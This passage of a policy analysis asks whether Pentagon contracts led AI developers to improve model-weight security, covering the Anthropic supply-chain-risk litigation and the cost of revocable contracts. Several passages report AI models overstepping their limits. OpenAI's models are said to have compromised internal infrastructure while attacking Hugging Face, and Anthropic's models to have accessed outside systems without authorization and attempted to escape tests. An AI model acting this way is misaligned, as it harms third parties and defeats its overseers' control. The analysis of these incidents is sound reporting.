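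The largest sum under discussion would instead pay for government-owned AI infrastructure. The administration asked Congress for $46 billion for this in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is 230 times the ceiling of a 2025 award and within the range that Nevo expects full-scale secure data centers to cost, so it could pay for the high-security facilities in the memorandum. But the request was part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted to pass through a special budget procedure, and by early December the package seemed to have hit a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Senate appropriators moved some of the package into their ordinary spending bill, including money for missile defense, autonomous systems and munitions.

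A much smaller proposal, in one of the 2027 bills that Field compares, would set up grants for small businesses and new entrants seeking CMMC certification. The grants could help a start-up that sells AI tools to the military, but they would do little to protect model weights, even if a frontier developer qualified as a new entrant.

If Congress paid for secure government data centers that only ran finished models for agencies, they would protect the government's copies of the core weights but not the developers' master copies. To protect the master copies, developers would have to move their training and research there, and they would want to know how much control over their work they would give up.

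## Whether developers would have paid for the security anyway

Defense work improves a developer's security only if it leads the company to do something it would not otherwise have done. Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without its contracts, but the order of events gives some clues, as does what Anthropic did after it lost its defense business.

### Contracts and upgrades by date

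The table lists the main defense agreements alongside the security measures that the four developers announced for their own systems. It omits the security of government products, such as OpenAI's FedRAMP authorization, because government work clearly caused it.

| Date | Defense business | Security of the company's own systems | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | OpenAI describes how it guards weights in research | Theft of weights |
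| February 2025 | | Google adds target security levels to its safety framework | More capable models |
| May 2025 | | Anthropic activates its ASL-3 protections | Possible help with weapons of mass destruction |
| 16 June 2025 | OpenAI's award | | |
| Early July 2025 | | OpenAI tightens internal access | Copying by a Chinese rival |
| 14 July 2025 | Awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI | | |
| August 2025 | | xAI claims it can stop motivated thieves | Its safety policy |
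| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI's classified agreement | | |
| 3 March 2026 | The Department excludes Anthropic | | |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic hardens systems across the company | Stronger models, more AI agents |
| May 2026 | Google, OpenAI and SpaceX agree to serve classified networks | | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI strengthens weight protection and encryption | Astra's hacking skills |
| October 2026 | | Anthropic adds goals for data-center security | Its growing data centers |

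No company gave a defense contract as its reason for any of these measures.

Anthropic's ASL-3 measures are the clearest case of security that came before an award. ASL-3 is a tier of protection that the company's own policy prescribes for models that might help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied it to its new model, Claude Opus 4, less than two months before the Pentagon's award. It did so as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed the tier. ASL-3 covers sophisticated attackers other than states, not just the opportunistic thieves covered by the previous tier. It has more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to model weights. Limiting outgoing data also required the company to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intruders.

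Anthropic could have had future defense sales in mind, since Palantir and Amazon had already announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies. But the ASL-3 controls protected Anthropic's own model weights, which no accreditor had asked about. The controls were also voluntary, and in its full report on ASL-3 Anthropic reserved the right to turn them off if it found that a model did not need them.

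OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Its 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes defenses against the theft of weights from its research systems, and a rule that several people must approve changes to the code that runs those systems. A larger overhaul took effect in early July 2025, about three weeks after the defense award. According to *OpenAI completes comprehensive security overhaul to shield AI models*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, employees could see an algorithm only if the company had cleared them for that project, and computers with proprietary systems blocked internet connections by default. The summary attributes the changes to alleged copying by the Chinese company DeepSeek. An overhaul like this takes months to plan, so the award probably didn't prompt it, though OpenAI would have known about the negotiations before the award.

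The dates for Google and xAI show very little about whether they would have paid for the security without the awards. Google set its target levels before its award, but that doesn't show it had working controls by then. xAI published its claim about thieves five weeks after its award, but the claim may describe controls it had before the award.

### How Anthropic lost its defense business

The Anthropic dispute is the closest thing to an experiment, because the company lost defense work for a reason unrelated to how well it guarded its weights.

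Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the chronology in the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

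The 180 days ended on 2 September, but the Department was still moving classified work to other models that month. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activity. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

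Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws at once, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation based on a defense procurement law about sabotage by an "adversary." Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she called it "unlawful retaliation." Her permanent injunction also covers related action by other agencies.

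The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers risks from "any person." The appeals court in Washington upheld it in September, holding that the government did not have to show hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had declined requests from an agency's researchers and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

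None of this evidence concerned the theft of weights, so stronger protection of its research servers would almost certainly not have saved Anthropic's contract.

The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The FASCSA order remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

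On 20 November Emil Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain, which does not rule out other uses. Civilian agencies can still buy from Anthropic. By 1 December, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic had put its security model Claude Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's GovCloud for public-sector cyber teams it approves.

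### Anthropic's security after the designation

Anthropic's published security commitments did not shrink after March. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its defenses in early April, a month after the designation, and gave it priority over research where necessary. The company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

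If each of those engineers costs $400,000 a year (an illustrative figure) and spent three months on the effort, their time cost about $15 million. That is more than seven times what the Defense Department had obligated to Anthropic at signing, and it excludes the cost of the researchers who also moved and of the product features the company postponed.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the effort. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using many more autonomous AI agents, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. All three would have applied without a Pentagon contract.

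But on 5 May, Anthropic postponed the first deadline for its work on isolated networks from 15 May to 30 September, according to the change log of its safety roadmap. The delay could be a sign of weaker motivation, because this work is the part of Anthropic's plans closest to SL5 and the Defense Department is the customer most likely to value it. Anthropic said it had moved the same resources to the broader hardening, which fits what it was doing that spring. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the goal, and it added new goals for the physical security of its data centers.

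Losing defense business did not visibly reduce Anthropic's spending to protect its core weights, which is evidence against Pentagon income having supported that spending. It is much weaker evidence about what a different contract could do, because no public term of the lost one required protection for the core weights. A clause requiring it might have affected that spending, and so might the clause's removal.

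Anthropic also still had reason to stay in good standing with government buyers, because it had civilian sales and might win its case. It had plenty of money too. It claims the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but it raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. A poorer developer might have had to cut its security budget.

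OpenAI offers a rough comparison, since it gained classified work just as Anthropic lost it. If defense work strengthened research systems, OpenAI's should have improved relative to Anthropic's after February. In July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure on their way to attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A single incident is a poor measure of security, and Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems, but the comparison doesn't support the view that OpenAI's new contract had made its research servers safer.

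### Spending after incidents

Embarrassing failures seem to have led developers to shift money and staff to security faster than any contract has. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, and began requiring stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code. OpenAI also stopped some frontier training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer, restarting one on 28 August.

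If the two-week pause idled a tenth of a research program that costs $10 billion a year (again illustrative), the pause cost about $38 million. By comparison, the Defense Department had obligated $2 million on OpenAI's 2025 award.

Some of these measures also protect weights. A cluster that blocks unexpected outside connections makes it harder for a misbehaving model to get out and for a thief to send files out. On 7 August OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption of weights for its more capable models, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra mentions encryption of checkpoints, which protects core weights in the place that accreditors seldom examine.

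The attack was not the only reason for OpenAI's August measures. OpenAI presented them as a response to Astra's expected skill at hacking, and Astra had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's own safety policy would probably have required stronger controls even without the attack.

Anthropic's case is similar. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests in an outside partner's environment. Its August post describes both the April hardening and the response to these incidents, and the company states that most of the hardening came first. Afterward it mainly added containment, such as a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test. Such measures do more to protect outsiders from the model than to prevent theft of the weights.

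The government also got commitments from Anthropic without buying anything. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that, to end the export restrictions of June 2026, the company agreed to look for security risks, give officials early access to new models, quickly share information about ways around its safeguards, and work toward an industry-wide security standard. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the restrictions. It obtained these terms nearly four months after the Pentagon had declared the company a risk. The threat of losing the whole market gave officials more leverage than a defense contract had, though the terms mostly concern misuse of the models.

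### Contracts the government can end

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that offers security help to any willing company, also makes defense income less certain. The White House text requires the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontracts, so a developer that sells to the Pentagon through Amazon or Palantir could lose that income too.

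The policies include the rule that companies may not disable or alter deployed systems without approval. Crowell & Moring reads the rule as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, and Nguyen and Horowitz both connect the memorandum to the Anthropic dispute. The text does not define how many incidents make a pattern.

Officials seem to have a good deal of discretion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published principles in July, a month after the memorandum, under which its defense contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Those limits resemble the ones Anthropic refused to drop, but OpenAI kept its contracts. A developer therefore can't easily predict which terms will lose it the business.

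An agency can grant an exception of up to a year when it needs a company for national security. Sharing threat intelligence is one of the listed grounds for an exception, so a developer that lost its contracts might still receive warnings about hackers.

The government can usually end a contract "for convenience," meaning without any fault by the contractor. It then pays for work already done and the reasonable cost of stopping. If it ends the contract "for default," the contractor may owe the government money. Neither kind of termination normally repays a developer for an enclave it built earlier at its own expense.

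This makes long-lived security harder to justify. The table shows two illustrative projects that each bring in $8 million a year in profit from defense work. An enclave costs $20 million and lasts five years, and a secure facility costs $50 million and lasts ten. The table assumes that the first year's income is certain and that the government may end the contract in any later year.

| Yearly chance that the contract ends | Expected gain or loss on the enclave | Expected gain or loss on the facility |
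|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million gain | $30 million gain |
| 10 percent | $13 million gain | $2 million gain |
| 25 percent | $4 million gain | $20 million loss |
| 50 percent | $5 million loss | $34 million loss |

A modest risk of termination rules out the facility, even though it would earn more than the enclave if the contract lasted. Many SL5 measures, such as shielded buildings and special chips, are also long-lived.

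Revocable contracts may also help, because a developer that expects to lose a contract will prefer company-wide security upgrades, which keep their value afterward, to a military enclave, which may not. But this applies only to upgrades with enough commercial benefit to justify most of their cost, and the developer might have bought those without any contract.

The government could remove much of the risk by promising to pay for specified security work if it ends a contract early. Federal rules for multiyear contracts allow a cancellation payment that covers start-up costs the contractor has not recovered. The public terms of the developers' agreements include no such payment for security.

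### Gaps in the evidence

Four companies are a very small sample, and only one of them has lost its defense business. The Pentagon also gave the contracts to the leading developers, which were the ones most likely to improve their security as their models became more capable.

Several things that could have affected Anthropic's security spending also happened at about the same time. In the spring of 2026 the company was excluded from Pentagon work, finished a model with dangerous hacking skills (Mythos), put many more AI agents to work and was months away from selling shares to the public. If the exclusion reduced its security spending a little while Mythos increased it a lot, the published record would show only an increase.

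Almost all of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and their accounts have had gaps. In April 2026, the month Anthropic began its hardening, one of its models breached an outside system, and the company did not notice for about three months. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, notes that Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic had also announced filters against biological weapons along with its ASL-3 security controls, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations went unfiltered for eleven months. Those filters did not protect weights, but the lapse is a reason to doubt that every control a company announces works everywhere from the first day.

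The companies hold better data. Anthropic shares an unredacted version of its safety roadmap with all full-time employees and its board, so comparing the versions from before and after 3 March would show whether it dropped or weakened any security goal. Monthly spending and staffing for research security at all four developers, from early 2024 onward, would show whether either rose around the dates of the contracts. The documents in which managers approved each upgrade would help most, because they would show whether anyone mentioned a defense customer. As a newly listed company, Anthropic must describe in its annual report how it manages cybersecurity risk, but it does not have to break down its budget.

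Future events could test this better than the records do. If the full appeals court rules for Anthropic and the company returns to defense work, any new controls on its research servers would be informative, particularly if its rivals did not adopt them at the same time. A defense contract clause on core weights would be more informative still, because researchers could compare the controls it required with similar ones it left out, before and after it took effect. Independent evaluators could check when the controls were adopted.
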